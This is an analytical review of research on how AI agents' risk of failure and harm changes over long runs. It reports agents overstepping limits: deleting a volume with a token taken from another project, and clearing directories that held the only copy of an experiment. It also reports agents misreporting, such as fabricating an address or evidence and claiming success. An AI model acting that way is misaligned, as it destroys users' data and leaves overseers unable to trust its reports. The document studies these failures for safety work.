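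A single value of *k* may also be too simple. Nguyen and Fithian found that a flexible curve, which allows for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted held-out results better than a shared-slope log-logistic curve on all 12 measures tried. The apparent hazard rate on the flexible curve is very low across the flat stretch and higher again on longer tasks, a pattern no Weibull curve can reproduce.

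The Weibull curve's predictions are absurd at the extremes. With *k* at 0.37, it predicts that a person with a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks lasting about 0.06 seconds. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at such high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, ideally unrelated. METR's suite had 228, of all lengths.

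## The view that risk rises as a run goes on

If the hazard rate rises during a run, an agent is more dangerous in its tenth hour than in its first. The case for a rising rate is that errors compound, which could happen in three ways. A model may make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in its context (the text it reads before choosing each step). An agent may assume something false early on and act on it much later. And an agent that hits an obstacle may search more widely for a way past it and run into further faults. Nearly all the evidence concerns wrong answers and failed tasks. The main exception is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, in which Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 2,518 recorded runs for unsafe actions.

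Seeing past mistakes can't raise the hazard rate for an agent's first mistake, because the agent's context contains none until then. But an agent can make many harmless mistakes before a harmful one, and each of them could raise the response probability at the next fault.

### Mistakes in the model's own context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether past mistakes cause new ones, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

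A constant error rate could produce that result, so the researchers also measured how often each turn's addition was correct, whether or not the total before it was right. This accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. It fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as that share grew.

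Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which, for a record full of mistakes, includes another mistake.

Explicit reasoning removed the effect in their test. When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Asking models to check their earlier work did not fully solve the problem, and some made new arithmetic errors while checking.

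Most current agents reason before they act, so this result considerably weakens the case for compounding but doesn't remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution with each problem and told them to verify the draft first. On one set of contest maths problems, the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 52% to 18%. Stronger models lost much less. Across four such sets, GPT-5's results ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 6, and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, and the drafts came from other models, so this is weak evidence about how the strongest models react to their own mistakes. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

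Newer models still do worse on longer chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for simulated 3D worlds. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones, although the decline was smaller when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex. A constant chance of error at each step could also produce this decline.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a related experiment on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off. The model processed a ledger of 400 records, numbering each one and flagging any it had seen before. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Each later step would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the model still added one each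 time. The experiment therefore shows that an error can persist, not that it causes other errors.

Serval also found that errors in flagging duplicates rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200. The job had also become harder by then, which may explain what looks like a rising hazard rate. Some duplicates were now 150 or 300 records back, and the model had more records to confuse with each other. It missed duplicates from 5 or 40 records back no more often late in the run than early on.

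In recorded runs, agents' mistakes come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues studied coding and computer-use runs in which human annotators labelled the steps. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a similar pattern in tool calls. When an agent made a call that successful runs of the same task did not share, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be another such call. Neither result proves that one mistake caused the next, since difficult stretches of work also produce clusters.

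Clustering doesn't make risk keep rising either. Suppose the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If it is *a* after a correct step and *b* after a wrong one, the overall share of wrong steps settles at

$$w=\frac{a}{a+1-b}$$

With the software engineering figures, the share rises from 3.0% at the first step to 4.8% by about the fifth, and then stays level. With the computer-use figures, it rises from 5.3% to about 11% within about ten steps. Risk would keep rising over hundreds of calls only if something accumulated during the run.

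### Acting late on an early assumption

False beliefs can accumulate, because an agent that has accepted one may not question it again. The errors that Wang and colleagues traced in their 95 failed runs began early, as the falling-risk view would predict, but took a long time to show. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the median gap between the original error and its visible symptom was 5.5 steps, or about two thirds of the run, and the longest was 126 steps. Misread observations typically went unnoticed for longer than made-up facts (8.5 steps against 5).

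Most of these runs contained evidence against the mistaken belief, but agents rarely acted on it. In 32 runs, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify results, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. None of the 95 runs involved damage to an outside system, so these findings are about task failure.

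Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied a larger sample of 1,184 failed attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, by seven models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two people checked every label. In half of the failed runs, the model had made its decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure typically came at about step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of runs, was an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings.

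In one run, an agent made this kind of assumption after an environmental fault. It had to create a shared folder in a system directory and tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but got an error because the program could not be found. The agent concluded, without checking, that it lacked permission, and built the folder somewhere else. It then set the access rules and tested them in the wrong place. This did no harm, but the PocketOS agent made the same kind of mistake when it assumed that deleting a volume would affect only staging.

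Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, give an example that harms the user more directly. A hotel address lookup fails because of a rate limit, and the agent makes up an address and reports the lookup as successful. Their benchmark collects similar safety failures, none involving an attacker, in runs averaging 24 steps. But 536 of its 596 runs are synthetic, and the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the benchmark illustrates such failures without estimating how common they are.

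The same run can show either a falling or a rising hazard rate, depending on whether the analyst dates each failure by the original error or by the resulting damage. Dating by the error makes the early part of the run look riskiest, while dating by the damage moves failures later. The damage date is the natural choice for studying harm, since a false belief about a volume hurts nobody until the agent deletes that volume. But if damage typically follows the error by about ten steps, the delay can raise the hazard rate only over the first few dozen steps, a small part of a run of a thousand calls. For the delay to matter in very long runs, some false beliefs would have to have no effect for much longer, as might happen if the agent wrote them into its notes.

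### Wider searches and new obstacles

The extra steps an agent takes to get past a fault lengthen the run, but they don't in themselves make any single call riskier. The risk per call rises only if the agent, while looking for a way past the fault, goes somewhere more dangerous, such as another project's files, where the PocketOS agent found its token.

Zhao and colleagues found that once a run was past recovery, agents stopped quickly in only 18% of cases. In 24%, they noticed that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 26% of all failed runs, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim success, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. A false report misleads the user, so this is some evidence that one kind of harm becomes more likely once a run has gone badly wrong.

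The safety audit by Rahman and colleagues is the best evidence that harm itself occurs late in a run. They identified 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many occurred late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and deleted files or stopped processes to continue. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the benchmark scored the task as solved.

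A long run can cause an environmental fault by filling the disk with the agent's files. The fault rate can therefore rise during a run even if the agent's judgement stays the same. Logs, temporary files and open connections could have the same effect.

The audit has important gaps. Rahman and colleagues do not report how many of the 65 actions came late, or compare the rate per step early and late in runs. Two language models made the final judgements, and their judgements differed more on safety than on anything else. The actions were also rare, at roughly one for every 1,200 steps based on average run lengths, and not all of them were reactions to faults.

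### Reliability and "meltdown" on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant error rate would predict. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. The tasks fell into four groups by how long they take a person, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total.

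With the simpler harness, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, then levelled off at 52% on very long ones. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. When partly finished tasks received partial credit, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

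To test for compounding, Khanal and colleagues treated a long task as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks, so a constant success rate would predict 33% on long tasks, but it managed only 22%. However, applying the same calculation to all ten models shows that eight did better on long tasks than predicted, including DeepSeek V3, with 85% against a predicted 74%. The long tasks also took people at least six times as long as the short ones, so a fairer comparison would lower the predictions. These data therefore don't show that errors compound in most models.

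The researchers also point out that some models failed more often before finishing the first part of a task when the task was longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, this happened in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. They take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. It could equally mean that the very long tasks were harder from the start, since errors have had little time to build up so early in a run.

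Their measure of "meltdown" is meant to detect when an agent stops behaving coherently, for instance by going in circles or contradicting what it found earlier. It has nothing to do with harm, unlike the "accidental meltdowns" that Jha and colleagues counted. It looks at the last five tool calls and calculates how varied they are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool *i*. *H* is 0 for five calls to one tool and 2.32 for five calls to five different tools. The meltdown onset point is the first step where *H* is above 1.711 and rising.

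By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 4% of short tasks and 19% of very long ones. In the very long tasks, the median meltdown began at step 17. MiniMax M2.5's rate rose from 4% to 13%. The other eight models stayed at 4% or below throughout, although most of them completed fewer tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

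That would fit the idea of a widening search, but the measure is too crude to confirm it. Reaching 1.711 takes at least four different tools in five calls, which an agent working normally could easily do by searching, reading, editing and running a test. An agent that repeats the same call forever scores 0, so the measure misses the most obvious kind of loop. The measure also has more chances to trigger in longer runs. DeepSeek V3's rate did not rise steadily with task length (10% on medium tasks and 5% on long ones).

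### Repair

Agents also notice and correct mistakes, which is the main reason to doubt that errors keep compounding. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

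Most serious errors still went uncorrected. If about 433 successful runs recovered from an error and 1,184 runs did not, agents recovered in about 27% of the runs that needed it. Rahman and colleagues found a similar rate, 30.5%, though both studies rely heavily on Terminal-Bench. Recovery depended on feedback from the environment. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software engineering tasks, where failing tests expose errors, but only 19% of computer-use tasks.

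Correcting false beliefs changes how risk develops over a long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 0.2% chance per call of picking up a false belief that raises its probability of responding harmfully to a fault from 0.05 to 0.25. The fault rate is 0.02, as before, and nobody checks the work. If the agent also has a 1% chance per call of correcting a false belief, the share of runs in which it holds one levels off at 0.002/(0.002 + 0.01), or one in six.

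| | No false beliefs | False beliefs, never corrected | False beliefs, corrected at 1% per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses per 1,000 calls, at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful responses per 1,000 calls, at call 500 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Expected harmful responses in 500 calls | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected harmful responses in 5,000 calls | 5 | 23 | 8.3 |

With repair, the hazard rate rises for the first few hundred calls and then stays nearly constant. Even without repair, it can't go above 5 per 1,000 calls, because nearly every run has a false belief by the time it nears that rate. The rate could keep rising indefinitely only if false beliefs kept making each other worse.

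Models may not automatically get better at repairing their own errors as they become more capable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find without outside feedback.

### Checkpoints and fresh contexts

Developers can also interrupt the process by restarting the agent, restoring an earlier checkpoint or removing old mistakes from its context. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns made it much more accurate. This worked because the latest total contained everything the model needed, which is rarely true of real work. Lee restarted the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual path by halfway, and their success rate rose by 8.8 percentage points. Khanal and colleagues recommend starting a fresh context after a meltdown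 but did not test this.

Checkpoints help less when the mistake is part of the plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the mistake was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

Removing a mistake from an agent's history can even make its later work worse if the mistake's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had just saved a wrong value, edited their histories, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When they added a note that described the error and gave the correct value, the new agent got 66% of its next targets right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When they rewrote the history so that the earlier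 agent seemed to have saved the correct value, the new agent got 44% right, compared with 50% when the history was unedited. The experiment measured task success, but the same problem could arise with harm, since an agent whose history no longer mentions a half-finished deletion has no reason to check what is missing.

A new session can inherit errors through its memory files too. In *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, one agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed objects correctly. The program reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. The agent had saved its verdict to memory as a fact, and every later session relied on it. That agent succeeded on 4.6% of its tasks, while two others with the same setup but without the faulty checker succeeded on 15.5% and 23.6%.

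## Whether existing data can show which view is right

The half-life and Weibull fits both use METR's data on which tasks agents finish, so the same runs have supported both constant and falling risk. The data compare short tasks with different, longer tasks, which may also be harder or easier for their length. These differences can make a constant or rising hazard rate look like a falling one. Running each task several times partly solves this problem, but METR's repeated runs measure task failure rather than harm. The nearest equivalent for harm is a small comparison of turn limits in which no tool failed.

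### How a mixture of tasks hides the hazard rate

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, whatever their length. In one case, the risk of failure is constant, at 10% per hour for easy tasks and 50% per hour for hard ones. In the other case, the hourly risk rises over four hours, from 2% to 3%, 4% and 5% for easy tasks, and from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80% for hard ones. An analyst who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones sees only the overall success rate at each length.

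| Task length | Success, constant risk | Apparent risk in the last hour | Success, rising risk | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | 30% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 24% | 58% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 43% | 19% | 49% | 15% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 16% | 44% | 10% |

The apparent risk is calculated from the drop in success, so a fall from 70% on one-hour tasks to 53% on two-hour tasks gives the second hour an apparent risk of 24%. The apparent risk falls in both cases because the agent rarely finishes tasks that are both long and hard. In the rising case, almost 99% of its successes on four-hour tasks are on easy ones.

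Reliability engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, first published in 1963), Proschan studied the air conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aircraft. In the pooled records, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had been running. When Proschan looked at each aircraft separately, the failure rate was constant, but it differed between aircraft.

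The rising case can occur with numbers other than those chosen here. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, showed that for all the usual textbook distributions with a rising failure rate, mixing in parts that fail at a constant rate can make the overall failure rate fall. In one of their examples, 70% of the parts wear out, with a *k* of 1.5, and 30% fail at a constant rate. The overall failure rate starts to fall when about half of the parts that wear out are still working.

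Pooling can mislead in the same way when the outcome is harm. In the simulated office and technical tasks that Dhodapkar and Pishori studied, agents at the second-lowest of five risk levels had a 46% chance of a safety violation within five steps, compared with 30% for agents at the level just below a violation. When the researchers separated the four kinds of task, the higher risk level had the higher chance of a violation, as expected. The lower level was especially common in research and communication work, where every run ended in a violation.

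### What a success curve leaves open

In November 2026 Ruiqi Zhao worked out how much a success curve leaves open, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The starting point is METR's log-logistic curve, which can also be written as

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

with *h* the 50% horizon and *β* the slope. Each task then gets its own difficulty *Z*, and the agent's chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

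$$p=e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* is a fixed time scale and *k* is the shape parameter within a single task. Doubling *Z* doubles the hazard rate throughout. The overall success rate at each length is *p* averaged over all difficulties, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

Ruiqi Zhao proved that some mix of task difficulties reproduces the log-logistic curve exactly for any *k* at or above *β*, and that no mix does so for a *k* below *β*. This is because averaging over tasks of different difficulty can only make the overall curve flatter than the curves within tasks. The slope therefore sets a minimum for *k* but no maximum. The same is true of a Weibull curve. The fits that persuaded Ord that the hazard rate falls had a typical *k* of about 0.6, which shows only that *k* within tasks is at least about 0.6. In one simulation, the hazard rate was constant within every task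 (*k* = 1), but a Weibull curve fitted to the overall results had a *k* of 0.53.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a quick estimate of the slope, *β*. On a log-logistic curve, *β* is 1 when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and below 1 when it is shorter than that. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts *β* between about 0.77 and 1. A slope below 1 is compatible with falling, constant and rising rates within tasks. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the slope more precise but would not rule out any of these three possibilities.

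### Two runs of the same task

Running a task twice adds information because both runs face the same *Z*. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$p^2=e^{-2Z\,(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z\,(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}$$

This is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This holds at every difficulty, so it also holds for the average, and the overall chance that both runs succeed at length *t* is *S*(2^(1/*k*) *t*). Under a constant hazard rate, for example, finishing a one-hour task twice is as likely as finishing a two-hour task once.

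For example, three values of *k* can fit a curve with a slope of 0.8 equally well. For tasks as long as the 50% horizon, where a single run succeeds half the time, these values give different chances that two runs both succeed.

| *k* within each task | Equivalent length for a single run | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling risk) | 2.38 times the horizon | 33.3% |
| 1 (constant risk) | 2 times the horizon | 36.5% |
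| 2 (rising risk) | 1.41 times the horizon | 43.1% |

Both runs would succeed 25% of the time if all tasks of that length were equally hard, and 50% of the time if the agent always solved half of them and never solved the rest. If the runs agree closely, much of the flatness of the overall curve comes from differences between tasks, so the curve within each task must be steeper than the overall curve.

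GPT-5's results on tasks near its 50% horizon can be used to estimate *k* roughly. It always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task and an overall success rate of one half, both runs would succeed in 40% to 44% of pairs of runs on the same task, depending on how the successes were spread across the mixed tasks. On a curve with a slope of 0.8, that corresponds to a *k* between about 1.4 and 2.5.

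Such agreement is common in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI system's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If each run had depended only on the system and the length of the task, they would have expected about 60%.

### Repeated runs in METR's data

Ruiqi Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's runs. Version 1.0 has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and version 1.1 has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The two versions share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. Zhao estimated *k*, with a 95% interval, for each of 33 models in version 1.0 and 20 in version 1.1.

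No model in either release showed a statistically significant decline in its hazard rate. However, many of the intervals were wide enough to include a decline, so these results don't rule one out.

The leading models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, showed signs of a rise. In version 1.0, these were o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All five had intervals entirely above 1, with best estimates of *k* between about 2.2 and 4.1. In version 1.1, the result depended on which tasks and runs the analysis included.

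| Data included | Leading models with *k* significantly above 1, version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed by human baseline runs | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | No estimate | 0 of 6 |

The human times affect the results most. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks, because the timed attempts were missing or unusable. Without those tasks, none of the ten leading models in version 1.1 had a *k* significantly above 1.

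Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models in version 1.1, the median *k* was about 1.5 with every task included, 1.3 with only timed tasks and 1.0 with only tasks whose times were estimated. Each subset is closer to a constant rate than the full set, so combining the two kinds of task may itself raise *k*. The comparison is rough because only 13 models had enough tasks with estimated times. Ruiqi Zhao considers the mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but could not confirm either.

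*Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports a related calculation by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under the same model, that gives a *k* of about 1.6 in both releases. This estimate comes from the same runs, so it adds little independent support.

### Treating a long task as a short one continued

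A *k* above 1 describes risk during a run only if the first hour of an eight-hour task, for example, carries the same risk as a one-hour task of the same difficulty. Nobody can check this with METR's data, because each task has only one length.

Without that assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that the likelihood of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a human would need for the task. An eight-hour task might depend on an insight that one-hour tasks don't require, and an agent that lacks it might make a critical mistake in the first minute. The agent's hazard rate would then be highest at the start of the run, even though the estimate of *k* would suggest that it rises during the run.

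This matters in practice because difficulty does not rise evenly with human time. It barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises much faster on longer tasks, and a value of *k* estimated from the whole range combines the two. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should keep its present shape on tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

Correlated runs could also produce a false rise. The calculation assumes that two runs of the same task are independent given its difficulty. But runs launched together may hit the same environmental fault, such as a server outage, and fail together. This would make the task look very hard and push the estimate of *k* up.

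For this reason, Ruiqi Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, and all five leading models in version 1.0 stayed above 1. A leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 would be needed to bring those models back to a constant rate. That is high, but the available test was too weak to rule it out for this group. Comparing different batches also does not correct for a fault that affects every batch.

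Other errors could instead make *k* look too low. Random mistakes in the recorded human times would tend to do this, and so would some ways of choosing which tasks to repeat. In an invented example where METR reran difficult long tasks more often, a true *k* of 1 was estimated as 0.87.

These are all estimates of task failure, and a rise in poor planning or premature submissions would be little evidence of whether the agent becomes more likely to delete something. The reanalysis weakens the case for falling risk by removing the main statistical reason to believe in a decline, but its support for rising risk is much less firm.

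### One task watched step by step

Researchers can avoid the assumption about long tasks by recording when each failure happens within the same task. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this in 84,540 runs of a simulated marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow or keep waiting for two. Taking one early counted as failure and ended the run.

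Across all eight models, about 6% of agents gave in at the first step and the risk was low afterwards, which looks like a falling hazard rate. But this average describes few of the models well. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late.

Even the curves for single models combine different risks, because the researchers told some agents to act as children, which multiplied the odds of giving in by more than eight compared with adults. The models are old by late 2026, and the agents knew which step they had reached and when the wait would end. The experiment is therefore more useful for its method than for predicting what a current agent will do after a thousand tool calls.

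### Unsafe behaviour under longer turn limits

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison for harm in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They gave agents simulated workplace tasks with a stated restriction on what the agent may do. In one scenario, an assistant may review a building permit but must not close it while a fire inspection is outstanding. They ran 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of 4 turns and once with a limit of 10. Unsafe runs rose from 78 (43.3%) to 89 (49.4%).

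A constant risk per turn would predict a much larger increase. If 56.7% of runs are safe after 4 turns, the risk is about 13% per turn, and the share still safe after 10 turns would be

$$0.567^{10/4}\approx 0.24$$

About 76% of runs would then be unsafe, rather than 49%. Taken at face value, the result is strong evidence that the risk falls.

However, the turn limit was only a maximum. A run ended as soon as the agent gave its final answer, and Jia and colleagues do not report how many runs continued past turn 4. Early endings could explain the result. If only 19 of the 102 safe runs had continued to turn 10, a risk of 13% per turn would have produced the 11 additional unsafe runs.

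Differences in risk between runs can also explain the totals. Suppose half of the scenarios never lead to an unsafe action and the other half carry a constant risk of 40% per turn. The share of unsafe runs would be 43.5% after 4 turns and 49.7% after 10, almost exactly what the researchers found. Large differences are realistic here because the comparison included both models that rarely act unsafely and models that often do. In a separate set of 224 runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 0.9% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 65.6%.

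The timing of unsafe actions gives some evidence about which explanation is better. Jia and colleagues located the earliest unsafe action in 170 unsafe runs from their main tests, which had a four-turn limit. In 93 of those runs (55%), it came in the first two turns. A constant risk of 13% per turn would give 57%, whereas the mixture above would give 74%. This favours early endings, although the sample was unbalanced, with 50 of the 170 runs coming from Llama 3.3 70B. Models also differed sharply, with the first unsafe action coming in the first two turns in nine of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ten unsafe runs but in none of Gemini 3 Flash's ten.

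The effect of the longer limit also varied by type of risk. In 35 scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, the share of unsafe runs rose from 63% to 80%. In another 35 about drifting from the original goal, it stayed at 63%. The researchers included extra scenarios of both types because they expected long interactions to matter most there, but only the results for accumulating errors matched that expectation.

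The comparison is even harder to apply to environmental faults because the attacker adapted to the agent. In every run, GPT-5.4 played a user who pressured the agent and adjusted each message to what the agent had just done, for instance urging it to go on if it paused. The risk at each turn therefore depends partly on when the attacker makes its most persuasive argument, whereas a fault such as a missing file involves no persuasion. Jia and colleagues leave tool failures to future work, so their experiment measures neither the fault rate nor the response probability.

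The difference is only 11 runs, and the labels add further uncertainty. GPT-5.4 also judged which runs were unsafe, and human reviewers agreed with it in 78% of comparisons.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would keep the task the same and vary how far the agent has got when it meets a fault. For example, the full task could be to move 64 tables of customer data between two simulated databases, and shorter versions could cover only the first 8, 16 or 32 tables. Ruiqi Zhao proposes nested tasks of this kind, with repeated runs at each length. Each short task would be the beginning of the long one, so experimenters would no longer have to assume that agents behave the same way in short tasks as they do early in long ones.

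In each run, the experimenters would plant a fault, such as a rejected password, at call 20, 200 or 1,000, with the point chosen at random in advance. They would use the same kinds of fault at each point, including some that clear on a retry and some that are permanent. If the response probability is the same at all three points, the constant view is right about the agent's judgement. A lower probability at call 1,000 would support the falling view, and a higher one would support the rising view.

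Runs that end early would complicate this comparison, because those that reach call 1,000 may have been better from the start. To compare the same runs early and late, the experimenters could save each run's state at call 20 and again at call 1,000. They could then take the runs that reached call 1,000, restart copies from both points, and plant a fault in some of the copies.

Putting a fresh agent into the saved workspace, with accurate notes on the job, would help to explain any increase in harmful responses. If the fresh agent handled the fault just as badly as the original, the likely cause would be the state of the work at that stage. If it did better, the more likely cause would be the original agent's accumulated context, as expected under self-conditioning.

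Experimenters can plant faults to measure how likely an agent is to respond harmfully to them, but this doesn't show how often faults occur naturally. That rate might fall as the agent repairs permissions or rise as it fills the disk. The experimenters would therefore also need runs without planted faults, to measure how often faults occur at each stage and how much harm the agent does when no fault occurs.

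Scorers would have to judge harm separately from whether the agent finished the task. To time the harm, they could use the rule in *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents. It defines the first hazardous step as the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if carried out, which excludes actions that merely look sensitive. Where existing labels were unreliable in that study, GPT-5.1 suggested a step and two people reviewed it independently. Runs whose records showed no clear first hazardous step kept their overall label but were left out of the timing analysis. For harmful responses, scorers would also need to record unauthorised actions that caused no damage, such as using a key issued for another purpose.

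The analysis could then follow Bogdanov and colleagues, who calculated the risk at each step using only the runs still in progress. It would need to count honest stops, finished tasks and harmless failures separately. Otherwise, an agent that became more willing to stop could appear to have become better at handling faults.

The required number of runs is manageable. Suppose the probability of a harmful response is 5% at call 20 and 10% at call 1,000. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, an experiment would need roughly 430 independent runs at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, the experimenters would have to spread the runs over many tasks and repeat each task enough times to measure that similarity.

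## Whether more tools and more complex environments raise the risk

Companies that give agents longer tasks usually also connect them to more systems, so run length and tool count tend to rise together. It helps to keep separate counts of the tools an agent has installed, the tools it uses and the calls it makes. An agent might have 40 tools installed, use 6 of them and make 300 calls. In the shared formula, the 34 unused tools add no faults because they receive no calls.

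A tool that a task doesn't normally require can still change the probability of a harmful response. It may make the right tool harder to pick out, or give a blocked agent a more dangerous way to finish the task. It may also lower the risk by giving the agent a safe alternative.

### Tools the agent doesn't need

Even a harmless, unneeded tool can change how a model behaves. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compares models' answers to 500 questions with and without access to a related tool that the questions don't require. With the tool available, models failed to give 1,056 answers that they gave without it. Adding one sentence of instructions raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points.

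Long lists of tools confuse some models more than others. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built simulated applications, such as a shop, a chat service and a stock trading account, with more than 300 tools in total. They gave four models the same tasks while increasing the number of irrelevant tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse with the full set, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely coped. Since the newer models handled it better, a few hundred tools may be becoming less of a problem. Much larger catalogues may still cause trouble. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes an experiment in which performance clearly fell as the number of tool servers grew from 1 to 11,100.

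An extra tool is more worrying when it is more powerful than the job requires. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents six tools that could each do the job. Three had broader powers than necessary, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. The three safer tools returned temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. The researchers counted how often agents turned to a powerful tool before they had tried all the safer ones.

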